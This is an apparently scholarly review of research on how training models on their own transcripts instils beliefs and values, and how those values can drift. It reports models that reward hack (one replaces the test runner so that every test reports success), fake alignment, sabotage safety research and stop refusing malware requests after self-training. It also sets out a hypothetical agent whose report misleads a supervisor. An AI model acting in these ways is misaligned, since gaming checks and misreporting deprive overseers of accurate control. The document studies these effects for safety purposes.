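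Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared different kinds of self-written text. They made up 75 news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, with five questions on each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)·*y*, and for one question the model must work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well with the news in context but poorly after training to repeat it. The two smallest models struggled even with the news in context.

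The researchers then had each model write paraphrases of the news, paragraphs about its implications, or questions and answers. In the question-and-answer format, the model wrote questions about a news item, then answered them in a separate conversation where it could see the item. The training data contained the questions and answers but not the original item.

Training on questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and coding, it brought the larger models almost up to their in-context scores, but a wider gap remained in the other subjects. Paraphrases had little effect on the 14-billion-parameter model. A worked answer shows the model how to calculate with a definition, which restating the definition in ten ways doesn't do. Some of the advantage may come from practice at answering questions, because the test also consisted of questions. Park and colleagues reported each run's best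 score on the test, which makes the trained models look better, though they found the same overall pattern at the end of training.

The order of the text also mattered. When the researchers put the news item at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer, the models learned almost nothing they could use without it. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. As in gradient starvation, the push toward a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. If the model gives the right answer probability 0.2 without the news and 0.99 with it, the news reduces 1 − *p* from 0.8 to 0.01, making the push 80 times weaker. The small push that remains mainly trains the model to answer when the news is present.

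This could be a problem for training on agent transcripts. An agent typically states a conclusion once and then applies it many times, so its later actions are predictable from what it wrote. Training on the whole transcript could teach the model to write the conclusion and to follow it once written, without teaching it to act on the conclusion when nothing in the context mentions it. Context distillation avoids this because the student model is trained without the notes in its context.

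The training text may also need to include the knowledge the conclusion depends on. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that adding prerequisite knowledge to a model's training text improved its inferences more, while adding surrounding context improved its recall of facts more.

### What happens when the notes come back

In context distillation, the student trains without the notes, so nothing in the training controls how it behaves when they are restored. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled instructions or advice into models with OPCD and then restored the original context. Students that had fully absorbed the context should have performed about equally well with and without it. But in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task, restoring the context lowered accuracy, turning many correct answers into wrong ones.

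The table shows four of the combinations. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered correctly or games won, first without the context and then with it. The last column shows the effect of a remedy called no-context anchoring.

| Model and task | Before training | After distillation | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 60.0 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 65.3 | 74.7 / 75.3 |
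| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 5.5 / 43.0 | 51.8 / 40.6 | 51.3 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 65.6 / 75.8 | 63.8 / 52.6 | 69.5 / 65.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with a 4B teacher, Frozen Lake | 0.0 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 86.5 | 74.5 / 70.1 |

On the medical questions, the instructions raised the untrained model's score by 13 points but lowered the distilled model's score by nearly 10. Wang and colleagues explain that the training loss sets a target only for *p*(*y* | *x*), the model's answers without the context. Its answers with the context, *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), also change because they depend on the same weights.

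Anchoring gives them a target. It adds a second term to the loss,

β KL( *p*(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ),

where β sets the strength of the term, usually 0.5. Training treats the answers without the context as fixed and moves the answers with the context towards them. This reduced the share of correct answers that the context overturned in 12 of the 14 combinations. For the medical questions in the table, it fell from 15.7% to 1.6%.

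In effect, anchoring teaches the student to answer as if the notes weren't there. That is harmless if the student has learned everything useful in them. But in the table's last row the notes were still helping, and anchoring lowered the student's score by 16 points when it had them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a better method would adjust to how much the student has learned.

They trained each model only once, and part of the measured harm is probably chance. In the game and maths tests, the models sampled their answers at random, so some correct answers would have become wrong on a second try even if the context had no effect. This may explain why a 1.7B model's maths score was almost identical with and without the context, even though 15.9% of its correct answers became wrong when the context was restored. One of the Sokoban notes also gave the winning moves for one board, which could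 mislead a model playing other boards. The medical result is harder to dismiss because the model always chose its most probable next token.

Park and colleagues saw a similar effect with a different training method. In most of their runs, models learning to answer without the news became worse at answering with it, although longer training often reversed the decline.

A model can also reach the same answers in different ways. On 16 Sokoban boards, Wang and colleagues compared the 4B model's internal representations of the same responses with and without the notes. Distillation brought the two closer together but didn't make them match. *SADA* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch in methods that convert a prompt into temporary extra weights. In the deeper layers, the internal states of a model with these weights diverged sharply from those of a model that had the full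 prompt.

An agent usually keeps its notes after training. If a developer distils a discovery, tests the student without the notes and then deploys it with them, the student could behave in ways that nobody has tested.

### How deep does a trained-in belief go?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined whether models treat trained-in claims like the rest of their knowledge. They chose 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on one at a time. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the fact were true. Training on such documents is called synthetic document fine-tuning. They compared this training with a system prompt written to argue for the same fact as persuasively as possible.

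One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model would use this claim without being asked about it directly, the researchers asked for software for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, among other things. Both trained and prompted models generally applied their false facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd facts.

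The models differed when the researchers told them they had learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model often dropped the claim, while the trained models mostly kept theirs. The trained models also kept their claims in debates against another model that pointed out contradictions. They were less reliable on claims that conflicted with basic knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a related difference in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the model accepted a false fact from its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Models trained on the fact usually presented it as their own knowledge and were less likely to give it up under pressure. Training an agent on its own conclusion could similarly stop it from naming the source. If an agent writes "According to my notes, some AI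 systems are people", a reader knows to check the notes, but the trained model may make the same claim without giving a source.

These results seem to contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models could hardly use what they had learned. The training text probably explains much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues' documents already discussed each fact's consequences in many settings. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents less varied but kept their number at 40,000, the models answered direct questions about as well but applied the fact much less in indirect tasks. An agent's transcripts may mention a discovery only in the kind of task where it arose, and so be more like the less varied documents.

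Even when the training documents are varied, a model can express a belief in one setting and not in another. One model learned a false law, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a similar gap in early experiments, where trained-in beliefs appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often not in the tasks they should have affected.

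Researchers chose all of these beliefs and another model wrote the training documents, so none of the beliefs were the trained models' own discoveries. A model's own conclusion may fit better with what it has already learned. That should make the conclusion easier to train in, since Slocum and colleagues found that training instilled a claim more easily if the model had assigned it a higher probability beforehand. But they tested isolated facts and say that larger systems of belief and beliefs about what is right remain untested. A change in a model's view of who counts as a person could involve both.

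### A belief that fails to guide later learning

A trained-in belief can pass this kind of test and still not affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task. Learning to reward hack can lead to the emergent misalignment that Evans describes. Earlier work found that this effect largely disappears if the training prompt says that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting, and Jose and Stastny confirmed this in their set-up.

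The same message had prevented misalignment when it was in the prompt. They then tried putting it in the weights by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably. But when reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

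In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a trait it had no strong connection with before. This time, models that learned to hack in later training also gave more answers reflecting that preference, in line with the documents. Jose and Stastny infer that training on documents can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one. Other explanations are possible, because they tested only one model and one training environment, and the documents about acceptable hacking had already increased misalignment on one test before any reinforcement learning.

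If they are right, changing what a familiar category includes could be especially difficult. In most of what a model has read, "people" means human beings. Training that adds "some AI systems are people" has to compete with all of that text.

### A half-consolidated concept of "people"

Suppose a developer trains a model on transcripts in which Herd's agent concluded that "people" includes some AI systems. No experiment described here trained a model on a category it had redrawn for itself and then ran all of these tests. But the experiments' results suggest the model could end up half-consolidated, using the new concept for some purposes and the old one for others. The table gives some plausible cases.

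| Request | Meaning the model might use | Reason to expect this |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether any AI systems are people | Wider | Direct questions tend to reveal trained-in beliefs |
| List the kinds of beings that count as people | Human only | Facts learned in one direction may not work in reverse |
| Clear files from a server like the one in the transcripts | Wider | The training text shows the concept in use there |
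| Estimate how many people a power cut would affect | Human only | Less varied training text helps less with indirect tasks |
| Find errors in an essay that calls AI systems people | Human only | The model trained on the false law of gravity rejected it when looking for errors |

Both meanings could appear within a single task. While clearing a server, the agent might ask another AI agent for permission before deleting its files, because it treats that agent as a person. It might then restart the server, which stops the other agent's work, and report that "no people were affected". The agent would be using the wider meaning of "person" when it asked for permission and the narrower one when it wrote the report. A human supervisor who read only the report would have no sign that the meaning had changed.

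Longer reasoning might not resolve the conflict. Slocum and colleagues found that once Qwen3-32B had settled on a true or false belief early in its reasoning, it rarely reversed it. If the same is true of how the model interprets "people", the wording of a request could determine which meaning it starts with, and it might keep that meaning for the rest of the task.

De Blanc's method for repairing a goal translates between one old ontology and one new one, but a half-consolidated model has no single new ontology. A translation that gives the right result when the model deletes files might give the wrong one when it estimates the effects of a power cut, even though the same rule about people covers both tasks.

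A developer could also easily miss this state. Suppose the model uses the wider meaning in 95% of direct questions, 60% of file tasks and 10% of impact estimates. A developer who asked only direct questions would conclude that the new concept had replaced the old one. If the developer then tried to undo the change by training the model to answer "no" to those questions, the model might still treat other agents as people when it cleared a server.

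## Do values pass into the weights along with the discovery?

When a developer trains a model on the work of Herd's agent, the agent's preferences could pass into the weights along with its new meaning of "people". Those preferences may have changed too, for instance towards protecting other AI systems, and could have affected everything the agent wrote, including text on other subjects. In several experiments on similar cases, researchers put a model into some state, usually with a prompt, have it write text, and then train a model on that text without the prompt.

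### A preference passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from text unrelated to that preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then had it continue 30,000 lists of random numbers. They used software to discard every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.

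The researchers trained a copy of the original model on these lists, without the prompt, and asked it to name its favourite animal. They also trained a control student on lists that the same model had written with no animal in its prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference transferred for several animals, including eagles and pandas, but the students for dogs, elephants and tigers named their animal less often than the control did. Preferences for politicians transferred better than preferences for animals. The control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of the Trump-loving teacher. Qwen also became less likely to refuse to name a politician; it had previously refused in 20% to 25% of answers.

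A teacher's lists were almost indistinguishable from the control lists. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Cloud and colleagues showed the effect with both system-prompted and fine-tuned teachers, and later studies have often used prompts. A prompted teacher more closely resembles an agent with a new idea in its notes, because it has the same weights as the student and its preference exists only in the context. Training the student on the teacher's lists is a form of off-policy context distillation in which the inputs never call for the preference. If an agent's notes make it reluctant to delete another system's files, a student might therefore acquire some of that reluctance from transcripts in which nobody deletes anything.

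### Why the starting weights matter

Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student start out as the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this and illustrated it with a small network that reads handwritten digits. In the set-up described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the network has its usual digit outputs and some extra outputs that the teacher's training ignores. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It still learns something about reading digits, even though its training includes no digit images or labels.

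A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training moved the teacher's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output changes by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on the output. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

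Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student's first step therefore can't take it away from the teacher, and it takes the student towards the teacher whenever the unrelated output reflects any of the teacher's change. If Δ was a small training step that strengthened a preference, the student's step strengthens that preference too, or at worst leaves it alone. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so nothing ties its step to Δ.

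*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this result guarantees only the first step, near the shared starting point. A large change in the teacher can make the teacher easier to distinguish from the student but reduce the share of the change that the student can recover. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) follows the digit experiment through many steps and reports evidence that the two directions stayed aligned and that this alignment contributed to the transfer.

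The calculation also doesn't quite fit a prompted teacher, because its weights haven't changed and Δ is therefore zero. It applies only if some small change in the weights would affect the model's outputs as the prompt does. That seems plausible for "you love owls" but much less certain for an agent's long argument about what a person is.

Hidden signals can sometimes pass between models that don't share starting weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites recent work in which preferences passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects. An agent's transcripts might cover a similar range, so a company that trains a new model on an older model's transcripts may not be able to rely on different starting weights to block hidden signals.

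### How robust is the effect?

Whether values pass into the weights depends heavily on the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. When they replaced the numbers with chess moves, the effect weakened but didn't disappear.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this transfer of preferences to the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves each original weight matrix *W*₀ alone and learns an addition to it, so that *W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*. The matrices *A* and *B* are narrow, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the addition can be. Preferences transferred best at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and didn't transfer at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

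The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen said "wolf" when asked for its favourite animal, after training at rank 32 on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, it said "wolf" 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
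| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

In every column, the figure is highest where the training and test prompts match. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. The student had in effect learned to prefer the animal when that word appeared in the prompt.

These results weaken the case that subliminal learning affects frontier models, if their developers update all the weights. They don't settle the question, because Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The results also show that a developer could miss a preference by testing a student model with a different system prompt from the one in its training data.

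Studies conflict on how easily altering the data removes the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removed it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites others in which it remained in faithful paraphrases and even in text with a contradictory meaning. If the latter results hold, rewriting an agent's transcripts in neutral language wouldn't reliably remove traces of its preferences.

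Testing for the exact preference may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how each of 30 traits in a teacher affected all 30 in the student. A trait's effect on the same trait in the student varied a great deal, but clusters of related traits reappeared across models and kinds of training text. A student might therefore not acquire the view that some AI systems are people, but still become more sympathetic to AI systems in other ways.

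### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

An agent's transcripts usually reveal far more about its state than lists of numbers do. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested what happens when a filter checks the answers but leaves the reasoning in. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one visible test was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case, and it cheated in 28% of its attempts.

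The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, picked honest solutions, and used a judge model and a manual check to remove any remaining cheats. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 solutions, including the reasoning but not the system prompt. They also trained a control model on honest solutions with the system prompt still in place.

The control model cheated less than before on new problems of the same kind. The model trained without the system prompt cheated more, even though every solution in its training data was honest. The reasoning traces may explain why. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a special case and then decided against it. Without the system prompt, nothing in the training text explained this attention to the tests, so the model learned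 to pay attention to them unprompted.

A hidden signal of the kind found in subliminal learning could also have contributed. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same text. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less than before, but still more than when they trained with the prompt in place. A purely hidden signal shouldn't pass between different models, so the visible reasoning must have caused part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the text, and a hidden signal may explain the difference. Training on the answers alone would have separated the two causes more clearly, but the researchers didn't try it.

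Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks the result supports the view behind his diamond story, that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. A commenter replied that training certainly makes the written reasoning more likely, but in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve the computation that originally produced the text. If so, a student could learn to write like a model that wants to pass the tests without wanting to pass them itself. The rise in cheating shows that training changed more than the wording of the student's reasoning, but it doesn't identify the motive.

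Filtering an agent's transcripts could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer discards every run in which Herd's agent refused to delete another agent's files and trains the student only on those in which it complied. If, before complying, the agent always considered whether the files belonged to a person, the student could still become more likely to refuse.

### When the prompt explains the behaviour

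Changing the prompt can also keep a trait from spreading. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data had no added instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals on other subjects. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, though often still in capitals.

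The method had similar success with emergent misalignment. It was tested on three sets of training data that make a model broadly misaligned: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples brought misaligned answers close to zero. The models still wrote insecure code, gamed tests or expressed unpopular tastes, so they learned the narrow behaviour with much less of the wider change in values.

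Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to correct. If a trait has probability *p* under the training prompt and appears in a share *q* of the training text, the average push toward it is *q* − *p*, as in the worked example of context distillation. The table applies this to cheating on tests. The probabilities are made up, but the shares for honest solutions follow Azarbal and colleagues' data.

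| Trait and training data | Share of text, *q* | Probability under the prompt, *p* | Push, *q* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, in dishonest solutions with a plain prompt | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Cheating, in dishonest solutions with a prompt that asks for it | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Cheating, in honest solutions with a plain prompt | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stated intention to pass the tests, in the same honest solutions | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

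In the last two rows, training pushes cheating down but pushes up a kind of reasoning that leads to cheating. For a model that already cheats 60% of the time, the downward push would be −0.6 instead of −0.1. This fits the results for the GPT-4.1 models, whose cheating rates started high and then fell. However, the formula covers only the model's behavior under the training prompt, and the benefit of inoculation depends on its behavior without that prompt.

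Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They trained a small Qwen model on coding solutions that all cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth was this Qwen model, which no instruction could induce to cheat before training. Wording also mattered, with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reducing flattery much more than the same instruction beginning with "Respond".

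Inoculation experiments also suggest what a student learns from lists of numbers. Tan and colleagues reproduced subliminal learning in GPT-4.1, which went from naming owls as its favourite animal about 10% of the time to 25%. Adding a prompt about either loving or hating owls to the training data prevented the rise, but adding one about loving birds did not. They suggest that the student had mainly learned to give the word "owl" more prominence. A model could do that without favouring owls in its actions, so naming an animal more often is weak evidence that a value has passed into the weights.

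Recontextualisation means generating text under one prompt and training on it under another. Azarbal and colleagues did this in the harmful direction in their experiment, by replacing a prompt that encouraged cheating with an innocent one. Wichers and colleagues outline a protective version for reinforcement learning, in which the model answers an ordinary prompt and then trains as though the prompt had asked for the bad behaviour. The model therefore never works under an instruction to misbehave, which is useful because such an instruction can make it start cheating sooner. Tan and colleagues cite related work by Azarbal and others in which this approach reduced the gaming of badly specified goals.

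Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts, including "You write secure code", could bring misalignment back in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for GPT-4.1 models with several harmless system prompts. Inoculation seems to tie a trait to certain contexts more than it prevents the model from learning the trait.

A developer who trains on the transcripts of Herd's agent also makes this choice, perhaps without noticing. If the agent's notes stay in the training prompt, they explain its unusual concern for other AI systems, and the concern may mostly stay tied to them, whereas if the notes are removed, the model may learn to show that concern everywhere. Context distillation removes the notes deliberately, so the method that best consolidates a discovery is also the most likely to spread the values that came with it.

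### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied values that changed as a by-product of reinforcement learning. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, a model first learned about three ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program before any test could run. It learned about them from either synthetic documents or its prompt. The model then trained on coding tasks where these tricks worked.

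After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which left the cheating in place.

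Later studies have reproduced this only in part. Jose and Stastny found the wider change, and their inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but their misalignment was inconsistent. One version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. The team also tried inoculation, but misalignment was too rare, and the error bars too wide, to say much about whether it helped, according to a reply under their post.

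One finding is that a model kept close to its starting behaviour by a KL penalty could learn to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Removing every transcript with suspicious reasoning would still leave this cheating in the training data.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and hints and let the models find the tricks for themselves. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. GPT-OSS, for example, found that it could replace the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success. Both models also cheated more often on some coding tasks they had never seen. But their scores on tests of broader misalignment stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. The models showed no wider misalignment even when they learned to cheat despite a prompt that called cheating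 unsafe and completely unacceptable.

Both models developed emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so resistance to it doesn't explain this result. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of separate tricks. Synthetic documents, by contrast, may teach a model to see "reward hacking" as a single trait and to connect it with a malicious character. They admit that their training may instead have been too short, or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks involved software.

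If their explanation is right, the effect of a trained-in behaviour on a model's values depends on which concept the model associates with it. A shift in the model's ontology would then matter more than a new habit. A model that learns to avoid deleting other agents' files as good housekeeping might change very little. But much of the writing about AI personhood also discusses whether AI systems should resist deletion or control, so a model that learns the same behaviour because "AI systems are people" might adopt other views that often accompany that claim, even if the agent's notes never mentioned them. No experiment has tested this, and the weak results of the replications are a reason not to assume it.

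### Instilling a character on purpose

Developers can also use a model's own text to give it values they have chosen. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this for 11 personas, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers first write a constitution, a document that describes the character they want. They then generate pairs of answers, one of which fits the character better, and train the model to prefer that one. Finally, they generate introspective text and fine-tune the model on it.

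Here people decide what the character should be before the model writes anything, so they can compare the result with that standard. When an agent revises its idea of a person during a task, developers have no such standard. They would have to work out from the transcripts what the agent now values before testing whether the student values it too.

Values that developers instil on purpose don't always last. Jose and Stastny cite OpenAI research in which training on documents about aligned behaviour raised a model's scores in situations like those in the documents. The improvement faded in more realistic situations or after further training on reasoning. A value that a model picks up as a side effect might fade in the same way, but nobody would be checking whether it had.

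### Conclusions the model reaches by itself

None of these experiments tests a shift that a model reached by its own reasoning. Researchers told the teacher to love owls, told the coding model to pass the tests, and wrote the constitution. Yudelson and Ivanov come closest, because their models discovered how to cheat without being told. But the models discovered tactics, and there is no sign that their concepts changed.

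A conclusion the model reached by itself could pass into the weights more easily, because the training text includes the model's written reasons as well as its preference. Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest that visible reasoning carries over to the trained model even when the answers don't reflect it.

However, a prompt such as "imbue your answers with your love for the animal" instructs the model to express the preference throughout its answers. An agent that decides halfway through a debugging task that AI systems are people might not act on the idea at all, and the rest of its text might show no sign of it. Training could then pass on the concept without changing the model's values.

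Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could give many copies of an agent a task that raises the question of what counts as a person, without suggesting an answer, and sort the copies by their conclusions. Each copy would then do unrelated work with its notes still in the context. The researchers would remove the notes and train separate students from the same starting model, some on the work of copies that accepted a wider meaning of "person" and others on the work of copies that considered and rejected it. Another student would train on the work of a model whose prompt stated the wider meaning.

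If the first two students differed in how they treated other AI systems, the agent's values would have passed into the weights through work that never mentioned those values. Comparing the first student with the one whose teacher had the statement in its prompt would show whether it matters that the agent reached the conclusion itself. The tests would need to cover actions as well as stated opinions, because a student can name an animal more often without caring about it. They would also need to use several system prompts, because a student can show a preference under one prompt and not another.

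## What happens over many rounds of self-training, and what can correct drift?

Most experiments on trained-in beliefs and values train a student model only once. But a developer could repeat the cycle, training each model on transcripts of new work by the previous one. A change in values that is too small to notice in one round could grow over many. Researchers often call this unintended change "drift".

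### Safety before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for drift in models that had trained on tasks they set themselves. Four of these models came from Absolute Zero, in which Python checks the model's solutions to its own coding problems. The researchers gave each model the same harmful requests before and after self-training. Three of their tests measure the share of safe answers. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, requests 160 malicious programs and measures the share the model refuses to write. The table gives the percentages before and after self-training.

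| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model refused 50 requests before self-training and only one afterwards.

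Part of the fall on the other three tests could reflect ability more than values. A model that has become better at completing tasks may also give fuller answers to harmful requests, and a judge is more likely to call those answers unsafe. Greater ability doesn't explain the lost refusals. But the coding models refused less than a third of the requests for malware to begin with, so they had much less caution to lose than a typical commercial assistant.

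Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training on two 7-billion-parameter models, tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found a clear, gradual decline.

They also tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks as it improves. Self-training raised the share of test cases in which it completed an unsafe action from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one edited the video. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in the CAPTCHA tests. These two comparisons involve few cases, since the whole set has only 140 across ten categories.

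### Can harmless data make a model less safe?

Shao and colleagues doubt the explanation is that the models wrote themselves bad training data. They examined the problems and solutions from Absolute Zero's self-training and found only ordinary coding tasks.

They then tested whether the training method mattered by using supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the starting model on the correct solutions that the 7B coding model had produced during self-training. The copy's safe rate was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't name the test, but 63.5% is that model's HarmBench score in the table. If the test was HarmBench, the starting model scored 70.5%, so reinforcement learning reduced the number of safe answers by 28 out of 400 requests, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 73.

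Shao and colleagues suggest that pressure to perform well on the task may be a main cause. They cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, perhaps because that training has only a shallow effect on the model.

Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because a model can learn to comply from data that contains nothing harmful. Each example contains a task and its completion, and presumably none shows a case where the model should decline. A search for harmful content would miss this, as well as the hidden signals that transfer preferences in subliminal learning. The agent in Herd's example could therefore become less careful about people after training on ordinary debugging work, whatever it had concluded about who counts as a person.

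### Drift without weight updates

Agents can also become less safe while their weights stay fixed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that changed only by accumulating notes. The agents saved notes on what they learned from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. They then faced harmful tasks, with the three most relevant notes added to the prompt at each step.

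The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful web tasks, in per cent. In the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

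The longer prompt made little difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that the notes mostly described how to carry out actions, such as opening a container and placing something in it. Such a note can be useful and innocent, but it encourages the agent to act and includes no guidance on when to stop. In a minority of cases, the notes had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed.

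Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe. Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks made it safer, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

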